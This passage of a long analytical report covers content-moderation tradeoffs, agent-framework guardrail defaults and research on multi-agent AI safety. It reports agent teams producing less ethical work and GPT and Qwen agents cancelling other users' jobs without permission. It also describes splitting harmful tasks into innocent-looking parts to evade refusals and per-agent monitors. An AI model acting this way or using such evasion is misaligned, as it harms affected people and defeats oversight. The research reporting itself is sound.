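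Over the same period, the prevalence of some harmful content rose slightly. Prevalence is the share of all content views that are of rule-breaking content. Meta estimates it by having reviewers label samples, and Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) calls it the most important metric. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a burst of such posts in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to reduce mistakes.

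The link was clearer in the next quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that US mistakes fell by more than 75% on a weekly basis, and attributes a further rise in violent content on Facebook to "changes we made to reduce mistakes". Meta then took steps to reverse some of the increase.

In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported worldwide precision for the first time: more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. The table tracks violent and graphic content on Facebook across these reports.

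| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which affected how they labeled samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

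The reported share roughly tripled in a year and a half. The actual increase in violence people saw is uncertain, because Meta changed how reviewers labeled the samples in 2025 and planned to use AI to help measure prevalence from 2026. Even so, Meta itself attributes part of the rise in early 2025 to the January decision.

Better technology has improved some results without an obvious sacrifice. Adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to large language models. Meta has also used such models to take harmless posts out of review queues, leaving reviewers more time for the rest. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes early tests in which new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If those results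 hold in general use, the systems would reduce both kinds of error. People still write the rules and make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account.

### Objections to the change

In April 2025, the Oversight Board criticized Meta's changes as "announced hastily" in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* and noted that Meta had published nothing about any prior study of their effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess whether reducing automated detection would do more harm in some countries than in others, especially those in crisis. Relying on user reports could well have uneven effects, since people in some places may be less willing or able to report abuse.

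Meta replied in June in an update to its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024). It said it had assessed the risks beforehand and had taken into account that other policies and user reports could deal with harmful posts. It agreed only to "assess the feasibility" of the Board's request to study the effects on immigrants, reduce any harm and report every six months. The reply does not include the earlier assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta expected the rise in violent content.

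SMEX, a digital rights organization based in Lebanon, argues that Meta's prevalence figures from before and after January 2025 are not comparable because Meta now measures prevalence under looser rules. If Meta stops forbidding a certain insult, views of that insult no longer count, and prevalence can fall while people see the same posts. This is a serious problem for hateful content, where Meta relaxed the rules. SMEX also suggests that prevalence looks low because Meta's filters now detect less. This argument is weaker because Meta estimates prevalence from labeled samples of what people view, so a post that the filters miss can still count.

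SMEX points out that mistakes naturally fall when a company removes less. Meta did remove much less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful items in early 2025, the fewest since 2018. As an invented example, suppose a platform used to remove 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and now removes 400, 40 of them wrongly. Its mistakes have fallen by 73%, but its precision has risen only from 85% to 90%, and it removes 490 fewer posts that broke the rules. A large fall in mistakes can therefore come mostly from removing fewer posts.

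Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found four times as many hateful comments on Facebook as in 2025. A Meta spokesperson questioned the group's conclusions and said the company's own data showed that hate speech was stable throughout 2025, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Both could be right if Meta's rules now allow many of the comments, so the company's reply does not answer the objection about looser rules.

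The change has not ended wrongful removals either. In October 2026, the Oversight Board criticized Meta for taking down posts about the American "No Kings" protests and the Brazilian election, as Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*. Meta blamed the removals on technical glitches.

### Working out Meta's exchange rate

With a precision of 91%, Facebook makes about ten correct removals for each wrong one. This ratio is an average over everything Meta removed, while the company's exchange rate between wrong and correct removals depends on the posts closest to the threshold. Suppose Facebook removes 900 posts with very high scores, of which 873 break the rules, and 100 posts just above the threshold, of which 37 do. Its overall precision is 91%, but it removes 1.7 harmless posts for each harmful one in the second group. Another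 platform with the same precision could have a much stricter threshold and a very different exchange rate.

The average also combines policies that may have very different thresholds. Meta could be removing terrorist propaganda on slight suspicion and bullying only when nearly certain, and the overall precision would not show the difference. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the figure covers "the majority of enforcement actions", and that the people who label the samples sometimes make mistakes.

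Combining precision with prevalence does not solve the problem, because they count different things. A wrongly removed post counts once in the precision figure whether ten people or a million would have seen it, while prevalence counts views. Meta also reported the early fall in mistakes for the United States, but the rise in violent content for Facebook as a whole. Dividing one by the other therefore cannot show how many extra views of violence Meta accepted for each innocent post it left up. For misinformation, Meta (2026) told a committee of the British Parliament that it cannot give prevalence figures as it does for content that breaks its rules.

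Like the pharmacy, Meta could find its real rates by having people review posts near each threshold. Publishing the results for each policy would show how many innocent posts it is willing to remove to catch one more threat or one more insult. It would also let outsiders see how far Zuckerberg's decision moved each rate.

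## Agent orchestration: framework defaults and divided tasks

Meta can restore a post that it removed by mistake, but an AI agent may do something that nobody can undo, such as deleting a file or shipping a medicine. The timing of a check therefore matters more for agents than for posts. Developers often build agent systems with a framework, a software kit whose default settings determine when checks run, which agents they cover and what happens when a check breaks. The tradeoff also depends on the orchestrator, the software or agent that splits a task, assigns the pieces and combines the results. A limit on the whole task may not appear in the instructions for each piece.

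### Checks that start at the same time as the agent

OpenAI's Agents SDK framework lets developers attach guardrails (automated checks that can stop a run) to an agent's input, output or tools. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that an input check starts at the same time as the agent by default. If the check finds a problem, it stops the run, but the model may already have used tokens (the chunks of text that companies charge for) or run tools. Developers can instead make the agent wait for the check, which OpenAI recommends to anyone who prefers "safety and cost over latency".

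Suppose the pharmacy rebuilds its assistant with this framework, and its input filter takes half a second. At a threshold of 0.8, the filter blocks 1,300 of the week's 100,000 questions. If each of those costs the full $0.03 for the large model before it is blocked, the default wastes $39 a week. Making the agent wait for the filter would save that money but add half a second to each of the other 98,700 questions, or 13.7 hours in total. For an assistant that only answers questions, the default looks like a good choice.

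The choice is harder if the assistant can also order medicines. Suppose that in ten of the blocked requests, the agent places an order before the filter finishes. Waiting for the filter would prevent those ten orders, but customers would together wait about 82 minutes for each order prevented. The pharmacy could instead put the same check on the ordering tool alone. If customers place 2,000 orders a week, this would add about 17 minutes of waiting in total and still prevent the ten. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* likewise advises developers to put checks next to the tool that causes the side effect.

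The framework did not always have an option to make the agent wait. In March 2025, a developer pointed out that an agent might delete a file before a check against deleting files could stop it (rach, 2025, *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*). An OpenAI maintainer replied that the framework was working as intended and that developers could run the check first in their own code. OpenAI added the option to the Python version in late 2025, with release 0.6.0, according to NewReleases, a site that collects release notes.

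The default has also needed fixes. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0* lists one that cancels the model's work when a check running alongside it finds a problem. For the JavaScript version, NewReleases' *github openai/openai-agents-js v0.4.13* lists one that makes some runs wait for such checks before completing a turn. Before these fixes, apparently, a model could keep working after a check found a problem, and a turn could finish before its check did.

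### Checks that cover only part of the chain

In the Agents SDK, an agent's input check runs only if that agent comes first in the chain, and its output check runs only if it produces the final answer. Suppose one pharmacy agent talks to customers and passes refill requests to a second agent, whose team has written a strict input check. When the team tests the refill agent by itself, that agent comes first and the check works. In the finished assistant, the customer-facing agent comes first, so the refill agent's check never runs, even if it passed every test.

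A check attached to a tool runs no matter which agent uses the tool, but such checks cover only the tools that developers define themselves. OpenAI's built-in tools for controlling a computer, running system commands and editing files bypass these checks, although they are among the tools that can do the most damage.

OpenAI recommends human approval for system commands and other sensitive actions. When an agent tries to use a tool that needs approval, the run pauses until someone accepts or rejects the action. This works even when the request comes from an agent deep in the chain, and the software can save the run so the reviewer can answer later. The main drawback is the time people spend reviewing. If a pharmacist spent a minute on each of the 2,000 weekly orders, approvals would take about 33 hours a week, so the pharmacy might require them only for controlled drugs.

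### When a check fails to run

A check can also break, for example because the model it relies on is unavailable. OpenAI has a separate Guardrails library, which adds ready-made checks to software that uses language models. A check that detects a violation blocks the request by default, according to OpenAI. But if a check fails to run, the library by default continues as if the request had passed. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "fail-safe" mode, although it keeps the service running without the check. Developers can choose a strict mode that produces an error instead.

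Suppose the pharmacy's filter fails on 500 questions during a brief outage, and 1% of them are harmful, as in the rest of the week. Carrying on would let five harmful questions through. Strict mode would stop those five but turn away 495 customers with harmless questions, or 99 for each harmful question stopped. The filter's team rejected a ratio of 100 to one when it chose a threshold of 0.6, so carrying on is consistent with that choice.

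OpenAI's example of a failure, however, is an invalid model name, a lasting fault that would make the check fail on every request. The pharmacy's filter would stop none of the week's 1,000 harmful questions, and customers would notice nothing wrong. In strict mode, the assistant would stop working, and somebody would probably correct the name within minutes. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends blocking the action whenever a review times out or is unavailable.

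### Defaults that change with an upgrade

The table lists the defaults that a developer accepts by leaving OpenAI's settings alone.

| Situation | Default | Alternative | What the default favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input check is slower than the agent | The agent starts anyway | The agent waits | Speed |
| An agent wants to use a tool | The tool runs | A person approves it first | Speed |
| A task takes many turns | The run stops after 10 | A different limit, or none | Lower cost |
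| A check in the Guardrails library fails to run | The request goes through | The software reports an error | Availability |
| A check in the Guardrails library rejects a tool call | The agent continues without it | The whole run stops | Finishing the task |

The turn limit works as a rough spending cap. If each turn costs the pharmacy $0.03, a question can cost at most about $0.30, but a difficult request that needs 12 turns will not finish. According to NewReleases, a later release let developers remove the limit, which they could previously only change.

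The same release changed the default model. OpenAI expected the new model to work better in most cases, and told developers who wanted the old behavior to name a model explicitly. A pharmacy that had never named one would have switched to the new model just by upgrading, perhaps with different costs and mistakes.

In release 0.6.0, the framework began condensing earlier messages into a single message when one agent handed a conversation to another. If a customer had mentioned an allergy early in the conversation, the next agent's answer could depend on how well the condensed version preserved that detail. OpenAI had tested the change and thought it worked better, but advised developers to test it with their own agents. A later release made the condensing optional.

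NVIDIA was more cautious with a speed improvement to its toolkit, NeMo Guardrails. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe a new engine that runs checks in parallel for unsafe content, forbidden topics and attempts to get around the rules. Developers have to turn it on, and the toolkit returns to the older engine if their setup includes something the new one does not support. Running several checks at once can save time without letting the agent start before they finish.

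### How dividing a task can lose a constraint

Suppose a pharmacy manager asks an orchestrator to increase refills without pressing anyone to reorder a medicine they no longer need. The orchestrator assigns one agent to find customers whose prescriptions are running out and another to write the most effective reminder. If the orchestrator doesn't tell the writing agent about this limit, that agent can follow its instructions and still write a pushy message.

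A limit can also fail when every agent has been given it. If the pharmacy allows one message per customer per week, the refill agent and the delivery agent might each send one, so the customer would receive two even though each agent kept to the limit. The orchestrator has to divide such a limit between the agents, as the manager divided the five seconds between checking and searching, or make one agent keep count.

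*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents behave less ethically than a single agent. It compared a model working alone with an "AI organization", in which several copies of the same model had different roles, exchanged messages and shared a goal. In each of the 12 tasks, the most profitable solution was likely to be unethical.

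Ten of the tasks involved a consultancy. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, based each client's request on a major enforcement action by a different US federal agency. One client was a regional bank that wanted to expand and increase its profits. This request was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which had pursued the same goal through discriminatory lending, leading to a $355 million settlement. In the AI organization, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and produced a joint proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing.

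A language model graded each proposal's business value with a rubric from consulting competitions. It graded ethics with a rubric adapted from Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The "ethics" score therefore measures whether a model follows its developer's rules, which is narrower than whether it behaves well.

In the other two tasks, a project manager divided the work among coding agents that approved each other's code. One task was to recommend the 50 news articles that would get the most views, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers scored ethics by counting false articles and missed sepsis cases, so these results do not depend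 on judgment by a language model. Because the single coding agent had a larger job, they also gave it more attempts.

The table shows the organization's average score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1. The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
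| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, the organizations did better on business and worse on ethics in all three settings. Dividing the work was enough to cause this shift, without anyone changing the model or telling it to care less about ethics.

Refusals explain only part of the difference. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score and a poor business score. On the original seven-point scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics with refusals included and 2.27 points higher without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them also found the organizations less ethical, with an average score of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. These raters were not ethicists, and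 they agreed only moderately with the language model about individual proposals.

### What went wrong inside the teams

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering them. Limits that the manager had not written into a job tended to disappear. In the news task, most single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a rule against headlines in capital letters, while most organizations used a language model with no explicit safeguards.

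Agents that noticed a problem often failed to stop it. In the consultancy, other agents ignored emails about ethics and then left the senders off later emails. An agent that refused to take part had little effect because the rest of the team continued without it. In one run of the news task, a coding agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation, and the reviewer approved it even though the reviewer's own code was more balanced. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own.

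Changing how the agents were organized made little difference. The researchers tried 90 arrangements with 3 to 16 agents, including strict hierarchies and teams of equals. They also report that simple forms of review did not close the gap. These results support their explanation, but the explanation comes from reading transcripts and cannot show how much of the gap each problem caused.

The results for Opus 4.5 are more encouraging, but a smaller gap could mean that the newer model is more careful in general or that its teams work together better. To separate the two, Shen and colleagues fitted this equation:

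score = baseline + β₁ · organization + β₂ · newer model + β₃ · (organization × newer model)

"Organization" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer model" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. β₂ measures how much the newer model changes a single agent's score. The gap between teams and single agents is β₁ for Opus 4.1 and β₁ + β₃ for Opus 4.5, so β₃ measures how much the newer model changes that gap.

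β₃ cancelled most of the gap in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but was close to zero in the news task. There, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics score by 0.213 and lowered the business score by 0.152 for single agents. Team scores changed by nearly the same amounts, so the gap remained. A better model can therefore close most of the gap in some tasks without closing it in others.

The gap also depends on who made the model. It was large for Sonnet 4, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini's teams did worse at business because the agents had trouble with basic steps such as formatting emails. When the researchers graded the GPT models against OpenAI's published rules instead, single agents and teams differed in only some scenarios.

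Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict, so the experiment cannot show how often teams behave worse in ordinary work. The models they tested are all at least a year old. An earlier title stated that AI organizations "are" more effective but less aligned. The current title uses "can be", which fits the evidence better.

### Changing the order of the agents

A team's decisions can also depend on which agent goes first. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, gave 5,760 invented credit applications to four agents in the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. Each agent read the application and the previous agents' opinions, and the last one made the decision. The researchers kept the model and instructions the same and changed only the order of the agents.

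With the smallest model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, approval rates ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% across the 24 possible orders of the four roles. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they ranged from 71.5% to 93.2%, a 21.7-point difference that means at least 1,250 applicants would get a different decision depending on the order. With a third model, Qwen 2.5, they varied by about 21 points across the eight orders tested. Putting the risk manager first tended to lower approvals, and putting the data scientist first tended to raise them. Yet the four roles' approval rates were much closer together when each worked alone.

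Bajaj and colleagues conclude that larger models make the problem worse, but the range of their approval rates fell from 59 points to about 21, which suggests the opposite. They have better evidence that larger models are more likely to follow one another. In the small model's teams, agents agreed about 90% of the time and later agents corrected about 20% of errors. In the large models' teams, agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors, so four agents would in effect give a company one opinion.

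The researchers also had the four agents judge each application separately and gave their assessments to a fifth agent, which made the decision. This removed the effect of order, but the small model then approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. Approval rates were similar for every group of applicants, so the system looked fair, but it was useless to a lender. The large model avoided this problem, approving 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high ones.

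These models are well behind those of late 2026, and the applications were artificial. Still, whoever sets the order of such a chain could alter hundreds of decisions without changing a threshold or an instruction. At a bank, that person might be an engineer who considers the order a technical detail.

### Agents that serve different people

The agents in these experiments worked on a common task. In Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, each agent served a different person, and the people's requests competed for something limited. The researchers compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. They tested up to five recent models on 77 scenarios in four settings:

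- researchers who shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight
- programmers whose changes had to go through a shared queue before a deadline
- patients who needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic
- friends who shared a food order or a booking

The table gives results for two Claude models in the first three settings, for teams whose agents could message each other. The budget and queue figures show what share of the best achievable value each system delivered. The clinic figures show how often each system booked the urgent patient in time and also found a new appointment for the patient who had to move.

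| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programming queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honored it about twice as often as teams did.

The budget scenarios show why nobody took charge of the whole. In one of them, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens from a budget of 100 million, so somebody had to decide which jobs mattered most. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. By contrast, agents built on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did.

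Runs with this interference usually produced more value than runs of the same scenario without it. The interference was therefore a tradeoff between the group's total output and each person's control over their own work. A company that chose its model for price or accuracy would also have chosen a position on this tradeoff, probably without knowing it.

Letting agents message each other did not always help. In the clinic runs available for both setups, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0% of the time when they could share only the calendar and patients' notes, and 69.5% of the time when they could also send messages. In many of the failures, an agent offered a later appointment because it was reluctant to move a routine one. In the food orders and bookings, the person's request almost always reached the agent that completed the purchase, but that agent had seen it before paying in only 47% to 67%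 of runs.

With an added lead agent told to rank jobs by value, budget teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator, but teams of 16 did not. In the programming queue, telling the agents which changes mattered most and which to leave out raised the result to about 97%. Both remedies resemble the announced prices that coordinated the pharmacy's teams, because the agents could act separately once they knew what the group valued.

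At the clinic, clearer booking rules raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3%, above that of a coordinator without those rules. A leader did not help with food orders and bookings, but software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages did. Rerunning failed Opus 5 cases with this block succeeded 73.1% of the time, compared with 45.5% for reruns without any change.

Better instructions can evidently offset much of the disadvantage of separate agents. But someone has to be able to give those instructions, and people whose agents use a shared calendar may have no common manager. Paliskara and colleagues also built their scenarios around conflicts, so the figures do not measure how often agents interfere with each other in everyday use.

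### A proof with three capabilities

These experiments show that teams can behave worse than their members. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that checking each agent separately cannot rule this out. The proof needs only three capabilities: a, b and c. The company forbids c, and the only way to get it is to have both a and b:

{a, b} → c

Suppose one pharmacy agent can match patient numbers to names and another can match them to prescriptions. Neither alone can reveal what a named patient takes, but together they can produce a list of patients and their medicines.

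Spera defines the closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, as everything an agent can eventually reach by applying the rules to what it has. An agent is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. For the two pharmacy agents:

cl({a}) = {a}

cl({b}) = {b}

cl({a, b}) = {a, b, c}

Each agent passes the safety check, but the pair fails. This can happen only because the rule joins two capabilities with "and". If every capability needed only one other capability to unlock it, one agent could reach any forbidden capability that the pair could reach, and that agent would have failed the check by itself.

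Spera acknowledges that the basic idea is old, since security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of permissions for decades. The theorem shows that safe agents can form an unsafe pair, but not that they usually do. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one earlier capability. Most such steps are harmless, such as booking a flight, which may require both a price and a visa check. The figure shows that rules with an "and" are common, not that 42.6% of systems are dangerous.

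Spera, who works at the software company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method, also argues that better component design cannot fix the problem. That claim is too strong, because the pharmacy could make the pair safe by removing either agent's access to patient numbers. But one team would then lose a useful ability, so someone with authority over both teams has to decide which ability is less valuable.

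### The whole system as a larger agent

One reply to the theorem is that a company should check the whole system. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, accept this point and write that a group of agents viewed as a whole "is just a *bigger* agent". This check is easy in Spera's model, where the software combines all the agents' capabilities and computes one closure in time proportional to the size of the rulebook. The hard part is writing a complete rulebook, because the check will miss any dangerous combination that nobody has listed.

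Franco and Gershenson show why certificates for individual agents are not a substitute. Suppose one agent sends the password "red" and another sends "blue", while a third does something dangerous when it receives "red" and a fourth does so when it receives "blue". All four are harmless alone. The red sender is also harmless with the blue receiver, and the blue sender with the red receiver. A certificate meant to approve every agent that appears in a safe pair must therefore approve all four, including the red sender and the red receiver, which are dangerous together.

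A stricter certificate could avoid this by rejecting any agent that might respond dangerously to some message, but it would also reject safe pairs, such as the red sender with the blue receiver. Certifying agents one at a time therefore involves the same tradeoff as setting a filter's threshold.

Checking the whole system gets harder with each added agent, because the number of possible situations multiplies. If five agents can each be in 1,000 states, the system can be in up to 10¹⁵ states. Franco and Gershenson prove that for agents with limited memory and time, a complete check is possible in principle but can take an impractical amount of work. A company can still test the whole system on realistic tasks, as Shen and colleagues did, but it will learn only about the situations it tries.

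Whoever does the checking also has to be able to see the whole system. Franco and Gershenson describe a dangerous program divided into two harmless pieces, each run by a different agent. A monitor that watches only one agent will approve that agent's piece, even if it would always recognize the complete program as dangerous. They cite experiments by Kothamasu and colleagues in which models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of complete harmful tasks, but only 5.5% to 16.6% when the researchers split the tasks into innocent-looking parts and used a separate session for each. A company that runs all the agents can give one monitor access to everything they do. When the agents belong to different companies, each with its own safety checks, those companies would first have to agree to share their records.

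## Software that settles conflicts between components

A company that can monitor its whole system still has to decide what to do when components conflict. At the pharmacy, a manager could coordinate the teams by announcing prices. Software can do some of this coordination instead. It can tune every component toward a common goal, block conflicting changes, work out compromises before anyone builds the system, or choose which agent gets each task.

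### A learned target for each component

A team's own measure can mislead it, as when Yang's extra rules improved the rule layer's score without stopping anything more. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) replaces such measures with learned ones. The company first defines a global reward, which scores the whole system's final output. The Optimas software then trains a local reward for each component, which scores that component's output and should rise whenever the global reward does.

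To train a local reward for the pharmacy's document search, Optimas would run a customer's question as far as the search and collect two different sets of passages. It would then run the rest of the assistant several times on each set and average the final scores. The set with the higher average becomes the better example of the pair. From many such pairs, a language model learns to score passages without running the rest of the assistant. For each pair, training reduces this penalty, where r is the local reward and σ is the same function as in the Rasch model:

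penalty = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

The penalty is 0.31 if the local reward scores the better set one point higher and 1.31 if it scores that set one point lower.

The aim is to satisfy an alignment condition. For any input x to a component and any two possible outputs y and y′:

if r(x, y) ≥ r(x, y′), then E[R | y] ≥ E[R | y′]

Here R is the global reward, and E is its average over the ways later components might respond. A search team that met this condition could focus only on its own score, knowing that any improvement would help the assistant or at least not harm it.

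Optimas then picks a component at random and adjusts it to raise its local reward. It tries several wordings for a prompt, and uses reinforcement learning for a small model that the company runs itself. It keeps the change only if the global reward also rises on a small set of test questions. Afterwards it updates the local rewards with new pairs, because a change to one component can alter what helps in another.

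Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems with three to five components each. The scores in the table are out of 100 and measure slightly different things in each task.

| Task | Before tuning | Best other tuning method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending products | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Answering medical research questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Searching biomedical records | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
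| Answering questions that need several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

The Optimas paper reports an average gain of 11.92% over the best alternative. For the product and code tests, however, it calculates the gain against a weaker alternative than the best one in its results. Using the best alternative for every test lowers the average to about 10.6%. Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. Compared with the untuned system, Optimas got about three more of the 99 product cases right and about two more of the 70 code cases.

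The local rewards ranked two outputs correctly 78% of the time on average, so the alignment condition held only roughly. That makes the final check on the global reward important. Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the process ends where no change to a single component would help. Changing two components together may still produce a better combination.

The company has to supply the global reward, and all five tests used a reward that measured only quality. The system that reads several documents scored 0.365 with ten passages and 0.360 with five. Software maximizing that score would choose ten, even though the company might well prefer five after counting the cost of reading them.

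The same system used an F1 score as its global reward. Here, that score measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer, so extra words lower it. As a result, the learned local reward for the answering component gave short answers higher scores, and the tuned prompt explicitly limited their length. At the pharmacy, a similar score could lead the answering model to leave out a warning about alcohol, and Optimas would tune the other components to support it.

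### An arbiter for shared network settings

Optimas needs access to every component. Mobile operators often lack that access, because open radio access networks (O-RAN) let them run control applications from several vendors on the same network. An application that protects service quality and one that saves energy may adjust related settings without either vendor knowing about the other. Earlier methods analyze the applications in advance to predict conflicts, but prediction is harder with AI agents, whose behavior can change as they run.

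*Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) tested two simple agents on a working 5G system with simulated radio signals. The system has 51 blocks of capacity to divide between two groups of users. The service agent raises the first group's quota when its delay exceeds 18 milliseconds, and the second group's when its data rate falls below 8 megabits per second. The efficiency agent lowers a cap on the total when less than 72% of the capped capacity is in use.

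These rules can work against each other. When the service agent raises a quota to reduce delay, it creates spare capacity. The efficiency agent treats that capacity as waste and lowers the cap. This increases the delay, so the service agent raises the quota again.

Slow feedback makes the problem worse. Each agent acts every five seconds, but the effects of an action take about seven seconds to show up in its data, so an agent can act again before it sees what its last change did. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sketch a proof that if the agents also amplify each other's reactions, the settings never come to rest, and swing by at least:

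step size × (feedback delay / time between actions, rounded up) = 2 × 2 = 4 blocks

The remedy, AURA, is an arbiter that receives the agents' requests and determines which ones reach the network. It requires only the change an agent proposes, not information about how the agent works. Each proposal must pass three checks.

- **Invariants** are conditions that must always hold. The two quotas together cannot exceed the cap, the cap cannot exceed 51 blocks, and the first group's quota cannot fall below a set minimum. The experiment began with quotas of 22 and 18 and a cap of 48, so the efficiency agent could have lowered the cap to 40 but not to 38.
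- **The dwell time** is a waiting period. After a setting changes, AURA rejects further changes to it for eight seconds, which is just long enough for the effects of the last change to appear.
- **The deadband** rules out changes too small to matter, here anything under one block.

When two proposals conflict, AURA prioritizes restoring service, then data rates, then efficiency. If it rejects a proposal, it gives the agent the reason so the agent can check the network again and propose something else.

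The table gives averages over five six-minute runs. Movement is the range over which a setting varied after the first 40 seconds.

| Setup | Movement in first group's quota | Movement in cap | First group's delay too long | Second group's data rate too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, no agents | 0 blocks | 0 blocks | 82.8% of the time | 0.6% of the time |
| Service agent only | 19.0 | 0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
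| Both agents, no arbiter | 10.4 | 8.4 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents with AURA | 1.4 | 0.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

AURA made both settings much steadier and almost eliminated the second group's problem. But the first group's delay did not improve. It was too long 92.9% of the time, the worst of the four figures. To find out why, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang fixed the settings at the values AURA had reached and removed the agents. Delay was then too long 87.0% of the time, which leaves about six points unexplained. The simulated equipment often exceeded 18 milliseconds whatever the agents did, so the high figures in every row are weak evidence about real networks.

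The invariants accounted for 537 of AURA's 548 rejections, and the dwell time for the other 11. The network settled at quotas of about 26 and 18, which added up to exactly the cap of 44, so the service agent could not raise a quota and the efficiency agent could not lower the cap. Raising a quota and the cap together would have satisfied the invariant, but AURA accepts changes to only one setting at a time. The priority order put service first, but it could not override an invariant. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang plan to allow joint proposals.

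The experiment gives stronger evidence that AURA steadies the settings than that the conflict between the agents unsettled them. The first group's quota moved more with the service agent alone than with both agents. With the service agent alone, the cap stayed still only because that agent cannot change it, and there was no run with the efficiency agent alone. When the heavy traffic returned in the second half of the test, the cap without arbitration moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs, so only one run reached the predicted minimum movement of four blocks.

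Fixed settings also did about as well as or better than AURA on every measure in the table. The case for running the agents therefore depends on the energy they save, which the experiment did not measure.

A pharmacy could use the dwell time without the radio engineering. If pharmacists need a week to grade enough answers, an arbiter could stop the search team from changing its number of passages for a week after the router changes. Each team would then see the effect of the other's last change before making its own. The pharmacy would still have to write the invariants and the priority order, as the researchers did when they chose the 18 milliseconds, the 72% and the rule that efficiency comes last.

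### Agents that negotiate requirements

Conflicts usually take less work to settle before the system is built, when they exist only between written requirements. *QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses five agents, all running on the same language model, to settle them at this stage. Each agent represents one quality: safety, efficiency, sustainability, trustworthiness (mainly security and privacy) or responsibility (ethics and legal compliance).

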